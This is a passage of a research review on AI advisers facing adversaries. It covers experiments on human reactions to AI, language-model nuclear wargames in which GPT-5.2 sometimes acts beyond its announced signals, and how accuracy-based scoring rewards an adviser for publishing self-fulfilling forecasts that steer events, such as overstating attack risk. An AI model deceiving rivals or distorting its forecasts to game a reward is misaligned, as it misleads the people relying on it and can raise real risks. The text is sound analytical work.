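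Defecting pays more in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the partner does, so financial incentives can't explain the drop in cooperation there. Players may have felt less obliged to be kind to a person who had left the decision to a machine, even though defecting would still cost that person money. Similarly, the Diplomacy players who knew that some of their opponents were machines lied to Cicero more often than to each other. An adviser that assumes the adversary only maximizes its payoff would miss such reactions.

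The effect may well be smaller when the AI only advises, since a human still makes the decision and can respond to kindness or insult. The study's design may also have enlarged the effect, because asking people for two choices side by side encourages them to make a distinction they might otherwise ignore.

These results suggest that a principal who gains from a visible commitment should treat disclosing its policy and disclosing that an AI computed it as separate decisions. The other side has to know the policy for the commitment to work, but it doesn't have to know about the AI.

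### Officials who learn about a rival's AI

People with professional experience of crises might be less easily swayed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that the Washington think tank held in early 2023. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power.

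The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups. In their intelligence estimates, one group read how far Purple had built AI into its military, intelligence and foreign-policy institutions, and the other read that this was unknown. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which followed a script that escalated the crisis whatever the players did.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation, but the exercise can't support such a broad conclusion. Neither group faced a rival known to have no AI, so the comparison only concerns how much players knew about the rival's AI. The groups were also small. If each had about 15 players, the share choosing a given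 option would have had to differ by roughly 35 percentage points to reach statistical significance.

The discussions did differ somewhat. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked mainly about what Purple's human leaders intended, although they worried that its automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparation for an attack. Players who lacked this information wanted more diplomatic contact, and they recommended surveillance partly to find out how Purple was using AI. So an adversary that is uncertain about a rival's AI may spy on it, which would help the adversary predict the AI's advice.

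In later rounds, Purple attacked the ally and then Green itself. Players now had to specify which part of Purple's military network they wanted to affect, such as its sensors, communications or decision-making. CSIS concludes that poor intelligence about a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun. It also warns that blinding a nuclear rival's systems could set off an automatic launch.

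### Competitors who all receive advice

Two experiments on competing firms in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) come closer to the question of advice, because the participants made every decision themselves. In the first, 107 people in the UK set prices between 10 and 100. Three firms competed in each of ten rounds. The firm with the lowest price earned that price and the others earned nothing, so each firm had a reason to undercut the rest. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three charge 10.

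Some participants received no advice. The others received a recommended price, which the software drew at random around an average of 55. In one condition, each firm received its own private recommendation. In the other, all three firms received the same recommendation and knew that it was shared, which resembles a complete leak of the day's recommendation.

The researchers expected people to stick to shared advice for longer, because it gives a firm some idea of what its rivals may do, but the results leaned the other way. On the fitted trend, prices began at about 37 for firms with private advice and about 30 for firms with shared advice or none. The planned test found no difference in how quickly firms abandoned shared and private advice, but an exploratory analysis found that they moved away from shared advice faster. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that when advice is shared, every firm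 knows exactly what price to undercut, so if rivals seem likely to charge 55, a firm can win the round by charging 54.

Neither kind of advice kept prices up. By the end, firms with private advice charged about 20 and firms with shared advice about 17, although the software was still recommending about 55. Firms without advice charged about 33, largely because a few kept posting very high prices, apparently hoping others would follow.

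Advised firms also rarely charged more than the recommended price. With private advice, 3.6% of prices were above it, compared with 10.8% when the researchers shuffled the recommendations between rounds. They propose that firms treated the recommendation as a ceiling because they thought their rivals might still believe in it. If so, the effect should have been stronger when everyone saw the same recommendation. It was slightly weaker, with 2.6% of prices above the recommendation, compared with 6.1% after shuffling.

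In the second experiment, 129 people in fixed groups of three chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. Higher total output lowered the market price. In equilibrium, each player produces 24.75 units and earns about 613 a round. If all three cut back to 16.5 units, each earns 817, but any one of them could then earn 1,089 by producing 33.

The software recommended the best response to the other two firms' output in the previous round, plus random noise. For one group, it also subtracted 8.25 units to nudge the firms toward lower output. Participants were not told about this bias. The table shows approximate results for the last round, calculated from the fitted trends.

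| Advice | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 430 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27 | 450 |
| Private, unbiased | 25 | 600 |
| Private, biased toward low output | 21 | 710 |

The biased advice raised profits above the competitive level without the firms communicating. Rebholz and colleagues compare this with RealPage's software, which allegedly helped landlords coordinate rent increases.

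The researchers interpret the advice as a signal about what rivals will do, but they acknowledge that they did not test this mechanism. The low output could also come from each firm simply following its own biased software, which would recommend no change once output reached 20.6 units per firm, close to where the group ended up. Every rival of an advised firm also had advice, so neither experiment shows how an unadvised firm reacts when it learns that a competitor has an adviser.

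The unbiased software treated the rivals' last output as fixed, even though the rivals were getting the same kind of advice. If all three firms produce one unit above the equilibrium, each firm's best response is to produce one unit below it. Firms that followed the advice exactly would therefore overshoot in every round, like the forecaster in the coin model when *e* = −1. The participants seem to have corrected for this. Firms that moved only part of the way toward each recommendation would settle at the equilibrium.

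### Opponents who cannot see the advice

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 176 people, mostly students, played rock-paper-scissors in a university laboratory. In one stage, 88 of them played 50 rounds with an algorithm's help against the other 88, who had none. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's earlier moves, such as a habit of repeating a winning choice. Playing alone, it had beaten about 60% of the participants. Advised players chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their choice or changed it.

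The advice made almost no difference on average. Advised players scored 50.13 points, where 50 is a tie, partly because they rejected half of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice. The half that rejected advice less often beat its opponents, while the other half lost.

Gill and colleagues suggest that people who know about the algorithm may try to choose their moves at random, which would leave it no habits to exploit. This is a conjecture, because they did not analyze the unadvised players' moves. Players who followed the advice did well, so many of their opponents may still have had exploitable habits, but the followers may also have been better players.

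In the experiment, participants rejected 61% of the recommendations that contradicted them when they faced a copy of the algorithm advising them, compared with 50% when they faced a person. The researchers suggest that people saw less value in advice that only made them equal to their opponent. A commitment fails if the principal overrides too much of the advice, so a rival could undermine the commitment just by adopting an AI, if that made the principal less willing to follow its own AI.

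In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate as well as compete. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned the Diplomacy-playing AI Cicero into an adviser called Pholus, which suggested moves and messages during the game. Forty-one people played in 12 games. On each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

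| Players | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Players with both kinds of advice tended to gain the most territory, and those with only message advice did slightly worse than average. People often reworded Pholus's suggested messages before sending them, so the acceptance rates understate how much of its language reached the other players.

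Some of Pholus's suggestions were attempts to influence a rival. In one game, Italy took Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. Pholus proposed replies that feigned ignorance. Italy's player ignored them and asked Turkey for support instead, and Italy kept Warsaw. Overriding the advice changed both who received Italy's message and what it said.

Gu and colleagues measured how the advice affected the player who received it, but not how opponents reacted to it. Their data might contain part of the answer, since players judged during the games whether their opponents' messages were true.

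In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) hid players' use of AI from their counterparts, so nothing on the screen showed whether an offer came from an AI. The 243 participants traded colored chips in groups of three, and each color was worth a different, private amount to each player. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. In one game, an adviser recommended offers and replies. In another, a coach commented on the player's planned moves. In the third, a delegate acted for the player without waiting for approval. Players could decline the help on any turn.

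People in an earlier experiment without AI achieved 53.7% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, although the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. Access to the adviser raised it by only 0.6 points. Even so, 44% of participants preferred the adviser for future games, while 19% preferred the delegate. Players consulted the adviser on 55% of their offers and sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so roughly two in five offers reached the other side as the AI wrote them.

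The delegate may also have helped people who didn't use it. In those games, players who made all their own offers gained about 22% more than players in the earlier experiment. The difference was not significant after correction, although Zhu and colleagues at one point call the spillover robust. They also acknowledge that stronger bargainers may have chosen not to use the delegate. The adviser games support that explanation, since they had about as many successful AI offers, yet players without AI did no better than usual. These players could not tell which offers an AI had made, so they could respond only to the offers themselves.

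### Learning from how fast an AI adapts

People can adapt to an AI's policy without anyone describing it to them. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked people to move a cursor to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size also depended on an AI, which kept adjusting its action to reduce its own cost. The researchers varied how quickly the AI adapted. Each version of the game had 30 participants and 25-second trials.

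When the AI adapted slowly, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted quickly, they ended up near the Stackelberg outcome with themselves as the leader, and their costs fell.

In the negotiation game, for example, a person always does better by holding firm against an AI that is slow to change its choice. If the AI responds at once, holding firm earns the person 1 and conceding earns 2, so the person learns by trial and error to lead by conceding.

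In a second experiment, the display also showed the costs at nearby cursor positions. These costs were accurate at each instant, but they were calculated as if the AI would not react. Seeing them moved people back toward the Nash equilibrium.

The AI in this study was the opponent, but the result probably also applies to an adviser whose principal follows its advice promptly. An adviser that answers every move with an immediate best response gives the adversary the advantage of leading. The attacker who baited the log-reading adviser with a cycle of eleven attacks exploited this advantage deliberately, and the people with the cursor found a milder form of the same exploit within seconds.

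In the first experiment, the AI itself did best at a moderate speed. This is weak evidence for moderation in general, because the researchers chose costs that put the AI's ideal outcome midway between the two equilibria.

### From participants to real adversaries

| Experiment | What people knew about the other side's AI | Reaction that the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT was deciding, or might be | Trust, cooperation and offers |
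| CSIS | How far the rival used AI, or that this was unknown | Choice of responses in a crisis |
| Rebholz and colleagues | Rivals had advice, and in some groups exactly what it was | Prices and output |
| Gill and colleagues | Not stated for the unadvised players | None by the unadvised players |
| Gu and colleagues | Not stated | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not which offers came from an AI | Gains of players who did not use it |
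| Isa and colleagues | Only its effect on their own cost | Cursor positions and costs |

The studies most directly tested how people react to knowing that an AI is in use, but mainly with an AI that made decisions rather than giving advice. In the test with shared prices, rivals saw the recommendation, but it was also addressed to them. The cursor experiments tested how people learn from an AI's behavior, but that AI acted for itself rather than advising someone. None of the seven studies let people predict advice by running a copy of the model, or compared unadvised opponents who knew about an adviser with unadvised opponents who did not.

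Students and online participants are probably a reasonable guide to how people first react in unfamiliar situations, such as when a stranger makes them an offer. They adapted quickly when feedback was clear, as the fall in prices within ten rounds shows. An enemy staff or a large company can also gather intelligence, consult specialists and study an adviser for months, so it may find patterns that these participants had no time to notice.

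The loss of trust toward ChatGPT is less certain to carry over, because professional negotiators may follow instructions that leave little room for such feelings, and attitudes to AI may have changed since the experiment. The exercises with experienced officials avoid the problem of student samples, but they were small, and the scripted rival could not respond to the players.

Experience also affects how much of the AI's advice shows up in the moves an opponent sees. In Diplomacy, novices accepted suggested moves at about five times the rate veterans did. When the advised person is experienced, opponents may therefore be reacting mostly to that person's own judgment.

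These studies don't give developers a value for the coin model's *e*, the attacker's reaction to each extra point of published probability. The shared price recommendations came closest, because the recommended price varied from round to round and every competitor saw it. But those competitors were deciding whether to take the advice themselves, not how to exploit someone else who might take it.

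## What do wargames and crisis simulations show?

In most of the laboratory experiments, people faced a rival's AI only briefly. A wargame lasts longer, and one side's move can change how the other behaves several turns later. An adviser would need to anticipate this kind of reaction. Researchers have had language models play the leaders of rival states, and armed forces have given AI tools to officers who plan operations.

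### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three language models against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The disputes came from seven scenarios, such as a race for rare minerals or a test of an alliance.

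On every turn, each model worked through three steps. It first wrote a *reflection* on the situation, whether it could believe the rival, and how well the rival could predict it. It then wrote a *forecast* of the rival's next action. Finally, it made a *decision*, choosing a public signal of what it intended and an action that could differ from the signal. It chose the action from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

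Both sides moved at the same time. Territory then shifted toward the side with the higher action, and it shifted further when the gap between their actions was larger. A side won the game by taking a 5-point lead.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in ladder points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Average bias of forecasts | 6 too high | 55 too high | 43 too low |
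| Forecasts within 50 points of the rival's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecasts 200 or more points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Actions within 50 points of the model's own signal | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Actions further above the signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Actions further below the signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |

These figures depend heavily on the scale. Conventional actions sit close together near the bottom, so a forecast of artillery exchanges (60) counts as correct even if the rival launches an all-out conventional war (100). The nuclear options are much further apart, so being off by one option there usually counts as an error. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last action, so it is hard to tell how much skill an average error of 85 points represents.

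The scale also affects Payne's claim that Claude built trust with honest signals at low stakes and then exceeded them once the crisis turned nuclear. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time below 200 points, but 27% between 200 and 500. Part of that contrast would appear without any plan to deceive, because small departures count as matches only near the bottom of the ladder and high actions are the most likely to exceed whatever the model announced.

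### Forecasts that leave out the signal

Each model forecast the rival's action before choosing its own signal. Payne asked for the rival's likely action, the model's confidence, the risk of misreading the situation, and reasons. The listed outputs did not include separate forecasts of what the rival would do if the model signaled restraint and if it threatened a strike. So the tournament never directly tested whether the models could predict how their own signals would affect the rival.

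Such a question would have made little sense within a single turn, because the forecast covered only that turn and the rival did not see the signal until the next one. Payne at one point describes signals as communication within the turn, but the detailed account of the procedure rules this out.

A forecast of this kind can be accurate and still be useless for choosing a move. Suppose a rival backs down after 20% of threats and 40% of conciliatory signals, and the model makes threats on 65% of its turns and sends conciliatory signals on the rest. If the model always forecasts a 27% chance that the rival will back down, it will be correct on average, but the principal can't tell from the forecast that conciliation works twice as often as threats.

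The models wrote about their influence on the rival, partly because the reflection step encouraged it. Payne explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that one aim was to see how the AI leaders thought their enemy saw them. The clearest cases involve accidents. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one, and only the side that had moved knew this was an accident. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that the rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw an opportunity in that. The prompts invited the models to consider revealing accidents, but no model did so in 46 accident turns, and rivals interpreted the escalation as deliberate. The models could evidently describe an effect on the rival's beliefs, but it is unknown how well they could predict its size.

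### What followed a threat

Payne's data on threats come closer to measuring influence. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%), and held steady or escalated after the other 208. Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. But those 208 include cases where the rival held steady, so the figures support only the claim that rivals usually didn't de-escalate.

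They also lack a comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. Threats may have helped if rivals de-escalated on 20% of those turns, or done harm if rivals de-escalated on 35%. Even that comparison could mislead, because a model is probably more likely to make threats when its rival is already pressing hard. GPT-5.2, whose actions often fell short of its words, made 241 of the 285 threats, so the 27% mostly reflects how rivals responded to one model.

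### Deadlines and past restraint

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's play changed most in these games. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200, while its rivals continued to predict that it would show restraint.

| Scenario | Turn | Rival's forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
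|---|---|---|---|
| Race for minerals | 15 of 15 | Claude: major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) |
| Standoff | 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) |
| Regime survival | 19 of 20 | Gemini: maximum conventional effort (100) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) |
| Fear of a first strike | 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

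In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2's actions had exactly matched its signals for five turns, and Claude predicted that they would match again on the sixth. But GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn, and it reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was certain defeat. Claude also had information about the deadline, and it could have made a better prediction by considering what a losing side would gain from restraint on the last turn than by relying on GPT-5.2's record.

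In the standoff, Claude was about one point short of outright victory, and it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakness. But Claude's lead had also left GPT-5.2 with little to lose, which helped cause the surprise. The adviser that reads logs in the two-gate game similarly overlooks its own effect on the attacker.

Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited a reputation for not following through in the regime-survival game, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The final turn doesn't look much like deception, because GPT-5.2 signaled 725 and chose 725. An accident then raised the move to full nuclear war. Gemini couldn't see GPT-5.2's signal before it moved, so it was extrapolating from earlier turns, including the previous one, when GPT-5.2 had signaled 350 but chosen 80.

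Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with a particular scenario, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Players in the regime-survival game read in their briefing that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. In the first-strike game, they read that the side that hesitated would be destroyed. That game ended on turn 5 of 15, too early for an imminent deadline to explain GPT-5.2's choice.

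### How much the rules matter

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That count seems to include threats to destroy cities, because they rank higher on the escalation ladder than battlefield strikes. No model made even a symbolic concession. The game's rules partly explain these results, since territory always moved toward the side whose action ranked higher. Threats against cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded first use, whether or not the models inferred this.

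*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now long out of date, in a simulation of eight nations over 14 simulated days. All five showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The nations responded to one another, but a single model played all eight in each run, so it faced only copies of itself.

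*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of this experiment to test whether simple changes would reduce escalation. The study used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 6.37 | |
| Think first about balancing objectives against unwanted adversary responses | 4.61 | 28% |
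| Randomness of the output lowered almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think first about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Instructing a model to think about unwanted adversary responses is close to asking it to consider its own influence. The instruction reduced escalation, though Elbaum and Panter report statistical significance only for the two larger effects. All eight nations received it, so each also faced other nations that escalated less, whereas an adviser to one side cannot instruct the other. The researchers also did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation could have improved its score just by giving way.

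Similar models can look very different in different games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models the same briefings and menus of actions that graduate students had used in four exercises. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and ChatGPT 5.2 was among the most cooperative. But in Payne's deadline games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use every time. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own AI-played game between two nuclear powers, and they say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the answer to that question. Language may be one factor. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether prompts in other languages could strengthen restraint.

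### Models beside human players

Solopova and colleagues also measured how often the models chose the same actions as the students. Agreement ranged from 25% to 54% in the first round and from 16% to 33% in the second. They suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops, but the study's design could explain the drop more simply. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while each model made both rounds of decisions for every country in response to a single prompt. The models therefore didn't know what the students had done, and no rival reacted to their choices. The wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, also had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures.

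In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched people on only 10 and 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is discouraging for using a model to imitate a particular enemy commander. The study couldn't test how China would react to a team's decisions, because the first decision had no effect on the second stage and the researchers assigned China's response at random.

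In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute held an exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia and reacted to the human players' moves. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 defense attachés and officers from 12 NATO countries handled a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression.

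These moves fit the situation, but participants felt the AI would have applied pressure whatever NATO did. Its behavior sometimes seemed "pre-determined rather than responsive". The prompt gave each Russian institution a weight in the decision, and NATO's actions could shift those weights only slightly. If NATO used force, for example, the defense ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Experts on Russia also found the AI too measured. It never made a nuclear threat, probably in part because the prompt penalized escalation.

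No AI advised the NATO side, so the exercise didn't test AI advice. But a developer might well want to train an AI adviser against a simulated enemy like this one. If that enemy presses on whatever the other side does, every recommendation will appear to have about the same effect on it, and the adviser could learn to ignore how its recommendations would influence a real enemy.

### AI on the planning staff

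Army planners traditionally test a *course of action* by talking through their own move, the enemy's reaction and their response. Instructors and students at the US Army Command and General Staff College gave much of this work to a language model supplied with doctrine, orders and handbooks on both sides' forces. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that when the staff described every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favored friendly forces. The staff then tested another course of action with two copies of the model in parallel. The copy given only the main effort and key tasks produced results the staff considered far more realistic.

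The article suggests that too much detail constrained the model's reasoning. A long list of friendly actions, with nothing comparable for the enemy, may also have made the enemy look passive. In either case, the simulated enemy's success depended on how the staff worded its own plan.

On one turn, three friendly companies took on more than five enemy companies. The model left the friendly side with 75% of its combat power and the enemy with 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic, but the model's output explained it by strong air and artillery support. When the staff weakened that support, the friendly figure fell to between 55% and 70%. The article treats this as proof that the original reasoning was sound. The change does show that the model's result depended on fire support, whose importance the staff had overlooked, but not that a real enemy would stay where it was under such heavy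 fire.

Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a larger exercise at the same college on November 12, 2025. Using AI, 32 officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without it completed two at most. The model again produced the enemy's reaction, and when it underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, the officers had to raise the enemy's lethality. Earlier versions had shown an unacceptable bias toward the friendly side. The article counts the nine turns as 900 because the group ran hundreds of random trials within each one. Running more trials reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a model that makes the enemy too weak in every trial.

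The enemy in these exercises could react to a plan, but only in ways the model imagined. No separate player tried to predict which plans the AI would favor and defeat them. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that in games like these, what a model writes can determine both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. Officers at the college reviewed the outcomes, which offers some protection against this problem.

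*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which a team asked Donovan, a military system running GPT-4o, for help with its plan. The recommendation ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to the AI, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. In a separate exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, the policy that students proposed was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation.

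Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and they describe no opponent in either exercise who adapted to the advice. The first team behaved differently from the West Point cadets, who seldom accepted wrong advice about the shape of an aircraft. A flaw in a campaign plan is harder to see than an error about an aircraft's shape. If staffs tend to anchor on a model's first answer, an adversary with access to the same model would have a useful clue to their plans.

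The US Air Force focused on speed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* covers the first Decision Advantage Sprint (DASH). US and Canadian personnel worked through a combat scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many "valid solutions" to problems such as striking a target or refueling aircraft. Since the AI scenario came second, practice may explain some of the gain. The article doesn't describe an opponent that adapted. Speed might not always be an advantage against one that did. In the cursor experiment, people did better when the AI adapted quickly, because they learned to lead it.

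NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a pilot in Stavanger, Norway, on November 28, 2025, that assessed AI as a referee, a player's assistant and the manager of a faction. When the AI played a whole game by itself, it kept the story coherent but made critical procedural errors. It was better at helping human players, and it followed the rules much more closely once the organizers supplied them in a structured format. The results NATO has published are about rule-following and clarity, not about how an adversary adapts to AI advice. An experiment on adaptation could combine the roles by having one side try to exploit the advice that the other side's assistant gives.

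### Evidence about models or about states?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between language models yield data about language models, not about the people who would make decisions in a war. They consider it a category error to treat a wargame as a search for the best strategy, because its purpose is to study human judgment under pressure. They also find it unsurprising that the models escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, while little has been written on how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials usually discuss their doubts in private, so those discussions don't become training data.

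Payne accepts part of this. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* quotes him describing the study as a look at "machine psychology". The paper says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with statistical confidence. But Payne also hopes to learn about human crises. If researchers can establish where models reason like people and where they don't, models could play through thousands of crises of a kind that has rarely or never happened.

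Whether this is possible depends on calibrating models against people, and researchers have done little of that for reactions to an opponent's choices. Payne's tournament included no human players. Lamparth et al. and Solopova et al. compared models with people, but no opponent in either study responded to the model's choices. Manning and Horton successfully predicted people's choices in simpler games, which gives some reason for optimism. But they could check their predictions against real players, and nobody can do that for nuclear war. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model able to mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are.

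The objection is weaker when the model being tested is the adviser. Its developers need to know how it reasons in a crisis, and they can learn something about that from a simulated one, although models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Matlin likewise thinks the proper use of these games today is to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions, and opposes using the games to inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case. The objection applies fully when a model stands in for a human enemy, but less so if the enemy's own staff relies on a similar model.

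Panda and Reddie would still let AI write scenarios, analyze players' notes and help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. They maintain that none of this requires a model to simulate human strategic judgment, but suggesting likely responses does seem to require some. Players can reject an implausible suggestion, but they may not notice if the list omits the response the adversary would actually choose.

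## Does rewarding accuracy teach an adviser to steer events?

An adviser that can predict how an opponent will react to a forecast can also work out which forecast would make the opponent easiest to predict. If its developer rewards it for being right, it gains by publishing that forecast, even when the number is false or the result is harmful. This incentive is the most serious argument against letting an adviser model its own influence. In the coin model the gain from steering was tiny because the attacker moved away from the forecast. The gain can be much larger when the opponent moves toward it, as a neighboring state might when it sees the principal mobilize.

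### What a proper scoring rule assumes

Developers usually reward forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error is one such rule. Its expected loss is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the published probability and *q* is the true one. As in the coin model, the first term is miscalibration and the second is remaining uncertainty. The forecaster controls only the miscalibration, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is also proper.

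All of this requires that *q* not change when *p* does. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) calls it action-neutrality and lists ways to ensure it, such as scoring the forecast against a proxy fixed before the adviser reports. If *q* does depend on *p*, the forecaster can also reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is smallest when the event is almost certain or almost impossible.

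### A forecast of attack

Suppose an adviser publishes a probability *p* that a neighboring state will attack. The government mobilizes accordingly, the neighbor sees the troops, and the true chance of attack becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Only a forecast of 0.6 equals the chance of attack that results from publishing it.

| Published chance | True chance afterward | Miscalibration | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
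|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so the score improves as the forecast probability *p* rises. A forecast of 100% raises the actual risk from 60% to 80% and overstates it by 20 points, but it still scores better than the honest forecast of 60%.

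On a quieter border, where the true chance is 0.1 + 0.5*p, the honest forecast is 20%. The best-scoring forecast is 0%, which lowers the true chance to 10%. The same rule therefore rewards overstating the risk on a tense border and understating it on a quiet one. Switching to the logarithmic score helps only partly. The best-scoring forecast on the tense border is then about 82%, which makes the true chance about 71%.

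### How far better scoring can help

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that any strictly proper rule can give a better score to a forecast that is not self-consistent than to one that is. This can happen even when the reaction to the forecast is mild and exactly one forecast is self-consistent. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme.

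They also showed that, with squared error and two outcomes, the misstatement cannot exceed the slope of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the attack example, the limit is 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, and the actual misstatement is 20. If the forecast has little influence, the misstatement is therefore small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10. These are toy cases, and nobody knows the slope for a real adversary.

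When there are only two possible outcomes, a developer can choose a scoring rule that makes the forecast's error very small. The incentive to steer grows with how steeply the expected score of an accurate forecast changes as the event becomes more likely, and the penalty for misreporting grows with how sharply that curve bends. An exponential curve can bend as sharply as the developer likes relative to its slope, which pushes the error toward zero. However, it also makes the stakes extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this defect. A model trained that way might forecast badly where the stakes were low.

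Even this remedy leaves a choice when several forecasts would each come true if made. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The exponential rule favors whichever end of that range the developer built it to favor. A 90% forecast would pass a calibration check, although it brings about a run that the 10% forecast would probably have avoided.

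With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. This limit applies to an adviser that has to distinguish between an attack on the main gate, an attack on the side gate and no attack, because those are three outcomes.

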